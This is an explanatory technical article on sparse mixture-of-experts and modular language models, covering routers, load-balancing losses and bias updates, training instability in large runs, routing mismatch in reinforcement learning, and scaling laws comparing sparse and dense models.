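# Sparse mixture-of-experts and modular models: how their parts are trained, combined and kept safe

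## What are sparse and modular models, and why build them?

A sparse model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) on any one input. A modular model consists of parts that people can train, use or remove as units. A model can have either property without the other. The most common sparse design is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. By 2026, it had become the usual way to build very large open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone may download.

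A sparse model can use only a small fraction of its parameters at each step, so it needs less computation than a conventional model of the same size. A modular model might let a hospital add a part trained on its own records, or let a developer leave out a part that holds dangerous knowledge. Simple arithmetic shows the saving in computation, but the benefits of modularity depend on whether the parts do separate jobs, which is much harder to establish.

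### The dense transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

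A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic. Most of those parameters are in the feed-forward networks, which hold about 90% of them in PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters that Google published in 2022. These networks are therefore a good place to start when making a model larger without increasing the arithmetic per token. They also process each token separately, so two tokens in one sentence can go through different networks without any change to the rest of the layer.

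### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that selects which experts process each token. Despite the name, the design does not assign experts to subjects such as law or chemistry, and experiments are needed to find out whether they divide the work that way.

Take a token vector $x$ and experts $E_1, \dots, E_n$. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W$ to get one score per expert, $s = Wx$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

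$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a step known as top-k selection. If $T$ is the set of experts it keeps, the layer rescales their weights to add up to 1, runs those experts alone and sums their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

Suppose there are four experts, $k = 2$, and the router's scores for some token are 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Softmax gives weights of about 0.22, 0.03, 0.61 and 0.14. Experts 3 and 1 have the largest, and after rescaling they count for 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 outputs the vector (1, 4) and expert 1 outputs (3, −2), the layer's result is

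$$0.73 \times (1, 4) + 0.27 \times (3, -2) \approx (1.54,\ 2.39).$$

Experts 2 and 4 do not run on this token, so during training they receive no error signal and learn nothing from it. An expert that is undertrained early can stay undertrained, so developers use load balancing, a family of methods that keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

Current models vary this routing method. Mistral Large 3, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral AI, keeps softmax and selects four experts, according to Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores each expert independently with a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router adds a correction to each expert's score when selecting experts but weights their outputs using the uncorrected scores. The V4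 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek use a different scoring function, and in their first three MoE layers no learned router chooses the experts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that a fixed formula assigns experts in those layers from the token's identity number, so the same word piece always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence is about.

Two refinements from an earlier DeepSeek design, DeepSeekMoE, have spread widely. One is to cut large experts into smaller ones. With eight experts and $k = 2$ there are 28 possible pairs. Cut each expert into four and select eight of the resulting 32, and the amount of computation stays the same while the number of possible combinations rises to about 10.5 million. The other refinement is the shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router. Its output joins the sum:

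$$y = \sum_{j} S_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where the $S_j$ are the shared experts. The reasoning, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is that every token needs some common knowledge. Without a shared expert, the routed ones would each have to store a copy. That argument is plausible but a shared expert is evidently optional. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 small experts, selects eight and has no shared expert. Its developers instead balance the load over very large batches of text, so that common abilities can form among the routed experts. The choice matters for anyone hoping to remove a capability later, because taking out a routed expert does nothing to what a shared expert has learned.

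### Total and active parameters

An MoE model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its active parameters are fewer than the total it stores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) released in April, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, or about 3%. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need roughly 33 times as much arithmetic per token, not counting the extra computation for attention on long texts.

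Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters are in its routed experts, as its published dimensions show. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Token vectors have 7,168 numbers, and each expert has an internal width of 3,072. Each expert is a gated feed-forward network with three matrices, so it holds 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or about 66 million. Across 384 experts and 61 layers, that comes to 1.55 trillion. Each layer runs six routed experts per token plus the shared expert, and together these account for about 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters. Attention and other components that run on every token make up most of the rest. Because these components and the shared expert always run, 3% of the parameters are active even though the router selects only 1.6% of the routed experts.

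Other large open-weight models have a similar structure. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with two shared experts and 896 routed experts, 16 of which are selected per token. Sources differ slightly on the figures for Mistral Large 4. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, gives 1.05 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for the preview of October 6, 2026. According to *Mistral Large 4* on the news site news.at, the model card for the weights released on October 29 lists about 52 billion active parameters and 128 experts, with four selected and one shared. The smaller models in the table below come from the DeepSeek report and from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

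| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | about 5% | 128 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 256 | 6 | 1 |
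| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | 32 | 4 | none |

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, NDTV reported that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 also had 1.6 trillion parameters and that several other Chinese developers had models with more than one trillion. The active share of parameters has fallen a good deal since Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B of December 2023, which used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%.

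Sparsity reduces computation, which depends on the active parameters, but not memory, which depends on the total (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A server handles many tokens at once, and different tokens need different experts, so all the experts have to be kept in memory. Even stored as 4-bit numbers, the 1.55 trillion parameters in the routed experts of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up roughly 770 gigabytes. Operators therefore spread such a model over several chips. In the Kimi K3 setups that *GC-MoE K3* examines, each chip holds 112 complete experts per layer when there are eight chips and 28 when there are 32. The system has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts. Even a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs four data-centre processors, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

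For small models, the trade-off can favor dense designs. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes Mistral AI's December 2025 release, which paired a sparse model of 675 billion parameters with dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion that fit on a single processor. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* converts trained MoE models into dense ones. Its dense version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion parameters in total, the same number the original uses for each token.

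Extra stored parameters are meant to improve a model's quality without a matching rise in computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, while using as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter dense model. DeepSeek's own tests of its models straight after pretraining suggest that much of the gain from size is in factual recall. V4-Pro scored 55.2 on a test of short factual questions, against 30.1 for V4-Flash, but on school mathematics problems they scored 92.6 and 90.8. These results fit the common view that total parameters act as storage, but they cannot prove it, because V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters. V4-Flash beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of the tests with less than half as many total and active parameters, so training data and other design changes clearly matter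 a lot too.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) separates total and active parameters more cleanly. In its smallest series of models, adding experts alone raises the total from 81.8 million to 764.6 million, while the active parameters stay at 81.8 million. The study found that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same text. Overfitting means learning the particular examples at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Organisations with small private document collections have the most reason to worry about this, and they are just the kind of contributor that modular designs are meant to attract.

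### Where the idea came from

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the modern form of the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted to reduce interference, in which training a network on one subtask can disturb the parameters that serve another. They trained several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network, an early form of the router, and tested the system on vowel recognition. On each example, the experts that predicted best received most of the training signal, and the gate learned to favour them on similar inputs. Small early differences between the experts therefore grew, and they came to specialise in different parts of the problem. The method saved no computation, because training had to compare all the experts on each example.

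*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, again with Hinton, saved computation by running only the top $k$ experts in a layer. It also added random noise to the router's scores, partly to spread the load across experts. The layer sat between the layers of a recurrent network, the standard language architecture just before the transformer, and the model reached 137 billion parameters. Google researchers then moved the layer into transformers. In the Switch Transformer (2021), William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer cut $k$ to 1 and reached 1.6 trillion parameters, the same total as DeepSeek-V4-Pro five years later.

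Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research and a co-author of the 2017 paper, proposed a broader goal called Pathways in October 2021. He objected that developers usually trained a separate model for each task, that most models handled only one kind of input, and that dense models used the whole network even for simple requests. He wanted a single system that could handle thousands or millions of tasks, learn which of its parts suited each task, and activate only those parts. It could then use its existing skills to learn new tasks. Only some of this has been achieved. PaLM, which Google trained the next year on software also called Pathways, was dense. Today's large MoE models handle many tasks and activate a small part of their network at a time, but their routers choose experts for each token in each layer rather than for each task. It is still a hypothesis that parts of these models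 match particular tasks, as Dean envisaged.

### The stages of training

Developers train a large language model in stages, and a part that joins at one stage misses what the others learned before it.

- Pretraining has the model predict the next token over a vast body of text and code, 33 trillion tokens in the case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
- Mid-training continues on a smaller and more selective mix, which DeepSeek used to add material on agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps with software tools.
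- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example requests paired with good answers.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

The last two belong to what developers call post-training. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's predecessor, describes pretraining as supplying broad general knowledge and post-training as turning it into useful behaviour. Developers also teach a model to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, after the experts and the router have largely taken shape.

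DeepSeek's post-training is partly modular. The company makes a separate copy of the pretrained model for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and gives each copy its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trains one final model to imitate them all. DeepSeek's report also calls these copies "experts", but each is a complete model with hundreds of experts in every layer, so "specialist model" is clearer. The final model has no separate coding part that a user could detach.

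### Three questions that separate the designs

MoE models are one of several ways to build a system from parts. The main designs differ in whether the parts are trained together or separately, what chooses between them, and what they share.

| Design | When the parts learn | What chooses | What the parts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE model | Together, in one training run | A router, for each token in each layer | Attention, the router and any shared experts |
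| Separately trained experts | Apart, then joined | A router, usually for each token | A common starting model and usually its attention layers |
| Adapters | Apart, each on the same frozen model | Usually a person or an application, for each task or customer | The whole original model |
| Router between whole models | Apart, often at different companies | A classifier or a set of rules, for each request | Nothing inside the models |

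A model assembled from separately trained experts looks like an MoE model but is trained differently. Several groups start from the same model, each trains an expert on its own data, and someone later combines the experts. No group has to share its data, but each expert has to work alongside others it wasn't trained with.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what an existing model does. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ of the original model untouched and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

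$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, it holds about 51 million numbers. If $B$ has only 16 columns and $A$ only 16 rows, the correction needs only about 229,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many. A company can keep hundreds of adapters for one base model and load whichever a customer needs. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes adapters highly modular. They are not sparse, because the base model still runs in full. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) cites several systems that mix the categories, including MixLoRA (2024), which builds a mixture of experts out of LoRA adapters.

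A router between whole models might send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The models exchange only text, so each is easy to replace. But each must store its own copy of general knowledge such as grammar, and the router has to choose a model before any of them has worked on the request. Some developers have instead replaced several models with one. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, an MoE model with 119 billion parameters, replaced three separate model families for following instructions, reasoning and coding.

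The MoE model is the only one of the four designs whose parts have never existed separately. An engineer can locate each expert, copy it to another chip or delete it. But all the experts were trained in the same run, each adjusting to what the others were already doing, and ordinary training does not optimize the experts to be useful alone or the model to work without them.

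## How is a sparse model trained so that all its experts are used?

Nothing makes an untrained router spread tokens evenly among the experts, and ordinary training tends to increase any initial imbalance. Developers counter this with penalties on uneven loads, limits on how many tokens each expert can process, and small corrections to the router's scores. Very large runs can still become unstable, and reinforcement learning adds a problem that barely affects dense models. Despite these difficulties, an MoE model can need several times less computation than a dense model of the same quality.

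### Why routing collapses

Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that parameter. An expert that the router does not select does not affect the layer's output, so the gradients of its parameters are zero.

The unselected expert's router score gets no gradient either. When the layer rescales the weights over the selected set $T$, the derivative of weight $g_i$ with respect to score $s_j$ is

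$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_i(1 - g_i) & \text{if } j = i \\ -g_i g_j & \text{if } j \neq i \text{ and } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin T \end{cases}$$

*Router Drift Control* (2026) explains that standard training treats the set of selected experts as fixed when it computes gradients. Selection jumps from one set to another, so it has no gradient to follow. The language objective can therefore shift weight among the selected experts, but it doesn't show whether another expert would have done better.

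Suppose that chance makes one expert slightly better than the others on common tokens. Training raises its score, so it receives more tokens, improves by learning from them, and scores higher still. The neglected experts stay close to their random starting state, so sending tokens to them would give worse results, and the router keeps avoiding them. This feedback loop is called routing collapse. A layer that stores 256 experts but uses only ten takes up as much memory as a large model while performing like a small one. It is also slow, because the experts sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

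Collapse can begin long after a run has started well. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee AI and Prime Intellect trained a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. In the first few runs, the loss fell as expected and the load looked roughly even. Then the routing drifted, some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. MaxVio, the busiest expert's excess load divided by the average load, held steady for some time and then climbed suddenly.

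### The balancing loss

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective. Let $f_i$ be the share of tokens that goes to expert $i$. The sum $\sum f_i^2$ is smallest when all $n$ shares equal $1/n$, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, because $f_i$ comes from counting tokens and a count does not change smoothly with the router's parameters. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017) replaces the counts with a smooth estimate of each expert's load and penalises variation in that estimate across experts.

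The Switch Transformer of 2021 used a simpler version, which is still common. It treats one factor of $f_i^2$ as a constant and replaces the other with $P_i$, the mean probability that the router gives expert $i$ over all the tokens:

$$L = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Multiplying by $n$ makes the loss equal 1 when all experts get equal shares of the tokens, however many experts there are. For example, if there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and the mean probabilities match the shares, then equal shares give $4 \times (4 \times 0.25^2) = 1.0$. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $4 \times (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08$. If every token goes to the same expert, the loss is 4. When each token goes to $k > 1$ experts, developers divide the counts by $k$ so that the shares still add up to 1.

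The gradient of this loss shows how it works. For one token among $N$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the derivative with respect to the score of expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{n}{N}\, p_j \left( f_j - \sum_{i} f_i p_i \right)$$

If the token's own probabilities are also 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the bracket is 0.52. The bracket is then 0.18 for the busy expert and −0.42 for each of the others, so training lowers the busy expert's score and raises the other three. Because softmax gives every expert some probability, the balancing loss can change the scores of unselected experts, which the language objective cannot do. The balancing loss does not train those experts directly, but raising their scores brings them tokens to train on.

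The loss can be near 1 even when the load is uneven. Suppose a router gives four experts almost identical probabilities, but the first expert's is always slightly higher. Each $P_i$ is about 0.25, so the loss is about 1, yet the first expert receives every token. The gradient still pushes toward an even load, but engineers need to watch the token counts directly.

Developers also have to decide how strongly to weight the load-balancing loss, because a heavy penalty sends tokens away from the experts that would handle them best. Trinity Large and *DeepSeek-V4* both use a weight of 0.0001. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a higher weight, 0.0005, meant to keep the load even on data unlike the pretraining text. All three apply the loss within individual sequences. A strong loss of this kind pushes a mathematics text to use every expert, which works against specialisation. EMO,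 a modular design, instead balances the load across many documents.

A router can balance load perfectly and still divide the work badly. If it assigned tokens at random, for example, the load would be even but no expert would specialise. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small MoE systems on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks and measured how much of each expert's training signal came from a single dominant task. Balancing losses evened out the load but barely changed this measure. The result may not carry over to large language models, since these were small classifiers, but it shows that an even load is not evidence of specialisation.

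### Capacity limits and smaller experts

The Switch Transformer also set a hard limit on each expert's load. Its software needed arrays of a fixed size, so each expert had a fixed number of places in every batch:

$$\text{capacity} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor $c$ of 1.25, each expert has 312 places. If the router sends 700 tokens to the first expert and 100 to each of the others, 388 tokens exceed the first expert's capacity, while the other three experts have 636 empty places between them. The 388 dropped tokens skip the layer's feed-forward step, but their vectors still reach the next layer through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

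A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but reserves more space that may go unused. The capacity limit also makes how one token is processed depend on the other tokens in the batch, which can leak information between users. Newer software can process a different number of tokens for each expert, and many recent models drop no tokens.

DeepSeekMoE splits large experts into many small ones, which gives the router far more combinations to choose from, but experts can become too small. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, tested this by raising the number of experts from 64 to 512 and shrinking each one to keep the arithmetic per token the same. As the experts shrank, the loss first fell and then rose. The loss was lowest when each expert's internal width was about one sixth of the token vector's length. When the load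 was poorly balanced across experts, the model was worse overall and the best expert size was larger, so better balancing might make even smaller experts worthwhile.

A later Amazon study, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), found less benefit from very small experts. In its tests, loss fell as experts shrank to about 0.6 times the width of the token vector, but at 0.3 times it was about the same or slightly higher. The ratio varies widely among commercial models. It is 0.43 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1 in Trinity Large, whose developers chose larger experts to process tokens faster.

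### Bias terms in place of a loss

A balancing loss and the language objective both act on the router's parameters, and they may pull in different directions. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a method that avoids the conflict. Each expert $i$ gets a bias $b_i$, a number that gradients do not affect. In the form that DeepSeek-V3 made popular, training goes as follows:

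1. The router computes a score $s_i$ for each expert.
2. It selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$.
3. The layer weights their outputs using the original scores, without the biases.
4. After each training step, the software counts the tokens each expert received. It subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the bias of every overloaded expert and adds $\gamma$ to the bias of every underloaded one.

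Suppose a token's score is 0.60 for an overloaded expert and 0.55 for an underloaded one, and $\gamma$ is 0.001. The gap closes by 0.002 per step, so the two scores are equal after 25 steps. Tokens that started with a larger gap still go to the overloaded expert. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 performed better with this method than models that relied purely on balancing losses.

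In the 2024 tests, adjusting the biases in steps of 0.0001 was too slow, while steps of 0.01 made them fluctuate late in training and upset the balance. Making the step proportional to the imbalance evened the load slightly but did not improve the model, so the researchers kept the fixed step. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a step of 0.001. Because the biases respond to the load over a whole batch, they can leave a severe imbalance within one sequence uncorrected, so DeepSeek keeps its small balancing loss to prevent that.

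### Instability in large runs

Trinity Large's early failures happened with bias balancing in place. The model has 256 routed experts per MoE layer and selects four. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the fixed step size of the bias updates caused the failures. If every expert has an ideal bias, a rule that always moves the bias by $\gamma$ will keep overshooting it and never settle. The combined step across all the biases also grows with the number of experts. Its length is $\gamma\sqrt{256} = 16\gamma$ for 256 experts, against $11.3\gamma$ for 128. The smaller Trinity models, with 128 experts, used the fixed step (with the biases re-centred each time) and trained without trouble. This fits the explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, and the team presents the oscillation as a hypothesis.

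Their remedy makes the step shrink as the load evens out. If expert $i$ receives $n_i$ tokens and the average is $\bar{n}$, the new step is

$$\Delta b_i = \lambda \tanh\left(\kappa\, \frac{\bar{n} - n_i}{\bar{n}}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.0005,\ \kappa = 2$$

The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The step is about −0.0001 for an expert with 10% too many tokens and about −0.0005 for one with twice its fair share. The method then averages each step with earlier ones to smooth out noise. The levelling off seems to matter, because in small preliminary tests a version without it evened out the load quickly but later became unstable.

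The new rule may not be what rescued the run, because the team was short of time and made six changes at once. Besides adopting the new rule, they stopped using a low-precision number format, added the sequence-level balancing loss, raised the number of dense layers at the start of the model from three to six, and kept tokens from attending to other documents. The sixth change was a penalty on large output scores, but a bug initially set its weight to zero, so it cannot explain the recovery. The team ran no experiments to separate the effects of the other five. After the changes, the load stayed even, and the model completed 17 trillion tokens of pretraining without a loss spike.

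Other developers also avoid a constant step. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that routing can become unstable late in large runs, when most of it has settled. The model's developers keep the step at 0.001 during warm-up and then reduce it to zero along a cosine curve, reaching 0.0005 halfway through the rest of training. Their schedule depends only on time, whereas Arcee's rule can still respond strongly if an expert becomes overloaded near the end.

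The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how evenly the experts are used. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) compares Muon, which many recent models use, with the older AdamW. In the larger of its two models, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer still had 2.2 to 2.8 times its fair share of tokens at the end of training with Muon, against 1.07 times with AdamW. With Muon, the router's scores in that layer had fallen toward zero, and for part of the run the biases determined most of the routing choices, so the token itself had little effect on which experts were chosen.

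Both DeepSeek-V4 models use Muon for most of their parameters. Their first three MoE layers use hash routing, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed formula. DeepSeek-V3 had dense layers at the start instead. Hash routing cannot collapse through feedback, because what an expert learns doesn't affect which tokens it gets. Each expert's load still depends on how often the word pieces assigned to it occur.

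DeepSeek did have trouble with the later layers. The loss sometimes spiked, and DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. DeepSeek then tried what it calls anticipatory routing. At training step $t$, the model computes its outputs with the current parameters $\theta_t$ but uses expert choices computed with older parameters, $\theta_{t - \Delta t}$. To avoid loading two copies of the model, the system fetches the data for step $t$ early, computes the expert choices at step $t - \Delta t$, and stores them.

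Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to the training time while it is on. DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a loss spike, following a short rollback, and later returns to normal training, so the effect on total training time is negligible. DeepSeek also capped extreme values inside the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the two techniques kept training stable without harming the model, but that they still lack a full theoretical explanation.

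A more radical option is to fix all the routing in advance. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grouter*, argue that experts in ordinary training must keep adapting because the router keeps changing which tokens they receive. They trained a small network to imitate the first MoE router of a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then froze it and used it to route tokens in every layer of a new model. The new model, which had 550 million parameters, needed 23.3% as much data as a conventionally trained one to reach the same loss. The comparison doesn't count the training of the original model, and the test is small, but it suggests that much of ordinary training goes into working out which experts should handle which tokens.

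The same study scrambled the routing at different points in training to test how much experts come to depend on the router. Scrambling it after 1,000 steps did little harm, but doing so later caused severe instability and spikes in the loss. Experts evidently adapt to the tokens they usually receive, which is a reason to expect difficulties when someone replaces a router or adds an expert to a finished model.

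### Why reinforcement learning is harder

For reinforcement learning, developers usually run two programs. A generation engine produces the model's answers quickly, and a training engine computes gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two can produce slightly different results, because they add numbers in different orders and rounding during addition makes the last digits depend on the order.

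In a dense model the resulting differences usually stay small, but a router can make them large. Suppose the two experts closest to the cutoff for selection have scores of 0.80001 and 0.80000, and only one can be selected. A rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. The training engine then adjusts experts that were not used to write the answer.

The training and inference engines often choose different experts for the same text. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the engines' token probabilities, which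 is zero when they agree exactly, was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B.

Their solution, rollout routing replay, records which experts the generation engine selected and makes the training engine use them. If $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the recorded set and $s_i$ are the training engine's own scores, the weights are

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T_{\text{gen}}} e^{s_j}}, \qquad i \in T_{\text{gen}}$$

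The router can still learn, because its current scores determine the weights. Replay lowered the divergence to 0.00075, which removed nearly 90% of the gap between the MoE model and the dense one. It slowed training by 3.45%.

A different approach changes the training objective. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately. GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, makes the comparison for a whole answer $y$ of length $|y|$:

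$$r(y) = \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose a routing change triples the probability of one token in a 1,000-token answer and leaves the others unchanged. GRPO gives that token a ratio of 3, but the length-normalized ratio for the whole answer is $3^{1/1000}$, or about 1.001.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on four sets of mathematics problems, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. GRPO reached an average score of 48.8 before collapsing at step 120. GSPO reached 66.8 without collapsing. They report that replay also prevented collapse and did better than GSPO overall.

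Later engineering reports give weaker support for replay. In tests of the reinforcement learning system *Relax* (2026), replay cut the mismatch between engines by about 38%, but the model's rewards followed the same upward curve with and without it. Replay added 32% to the time per step in an older system and 1.9% in Relax, which moves the recorded choices in the background. *Miles v0.1* (2026) cautions that replay may have little effect in asynchronous training, where generation runs ahead of the parameter updates and the engines' results differ for many other reasons. Replay seems to be a good precaution, though only some set-ups would collapse without it.

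Reusing recorded experts can also bias the gradients, because the router changes during training and may no longer select the same ones. *Router Drift Control* analyses this bias. An expert that the current router would select gets no gradient if it is missing from the recorded set.

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lets the routing change but gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted a lot, down to a set minimum. Minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but 0.2 suppressed too many tokens and slowed learning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes low-level software written to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and generation. This removes rounding differences as a cause of the mismatch, but the router can still change between when a model writes an answer and when it learns from it.

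### When sparsity pays

Developers use scaling laws to decide how sparse to make a model. These formulas are fitted to many smaller training runs and predict the loss from the model's size and design, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of MoE models over dense models fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues think this result came from training every model on the same amount of data. MoE models do best with smaller networks and more text, so a fixed dataset leaves them undertrained.

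Their own study covers more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It measures efficiency leverage, the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by what the MoE model needs:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

The most important factor was the activation ratio $A$, the share of experts that run on each token. With the arithmetic per token held constant, the loss fell steadily as the researchers added experts, and the lowest ratio they tested, 0.8%, was always the best. The leverage also grew with the training budget. One shared expert was usually enough in large runs. The fitted law combines these effects with the experts' granularity $G$, defined as twice the token vector's length divided by an expert's width:

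$$EL = \hat{A}^{\;1.23 \,-\, 0.0761 \log C \,-\, 0.117 \log G \,+\, 0.0167 (\log G)^2}, \qquad \hat{A} \approx A + 0.0163$$

The coefficients match the study's predictions if the logarithm is base 10 for the budget $C$ and base 2 for $G$. For $A$ = 3.1%, $G$ = 12 and a budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the exponent is −0.65 and the leverage is 7.2. With a budget of $10^{20}$, the leverage is 4.6. The constant 0.0163 makes the gains level off, so even with an unlimited number of experts, the formula gives a leverage of no more than about 14 at the larger budget.

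The researchers checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. The other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model's average test score was slightly higher, 45.5 against 44.0, though it used less than a seventh of the computation. There were larger gaps on some individual tests. The MoE model led by 16 points on a demanding coding test and trailed by 12 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

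The MoE model needs more memory because it stores almost three times as many parameters as the dense one. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, compared with 12 for the dense model. It also benefits from more training text. Under the fitted laws, the optimal amount at $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations is about 58 billion tokens for an MoE model that activates 7.8% of its experts and 36 billion for a dense model. An organisation with plenty of computing power but little data might therefore do better with a dense model, especially since MoE models overfit more when text is repeated.

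Tian and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for time on a cluster of chips. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a new law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters and combined it with measurements of real hardware. When they counted only arithmetic, they also found that the sparsest model in their range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive on each token, was the best. But very sparse models use hardware poorly, because the chips have to exchange more data and each expert works on smaller groups of tokens. If a model selects eight experts per token, a sequence of 8,192 tokens gives each expert an average of 512 tokens when there are 128 experts, but only 128 tokens when there are 512 experts.

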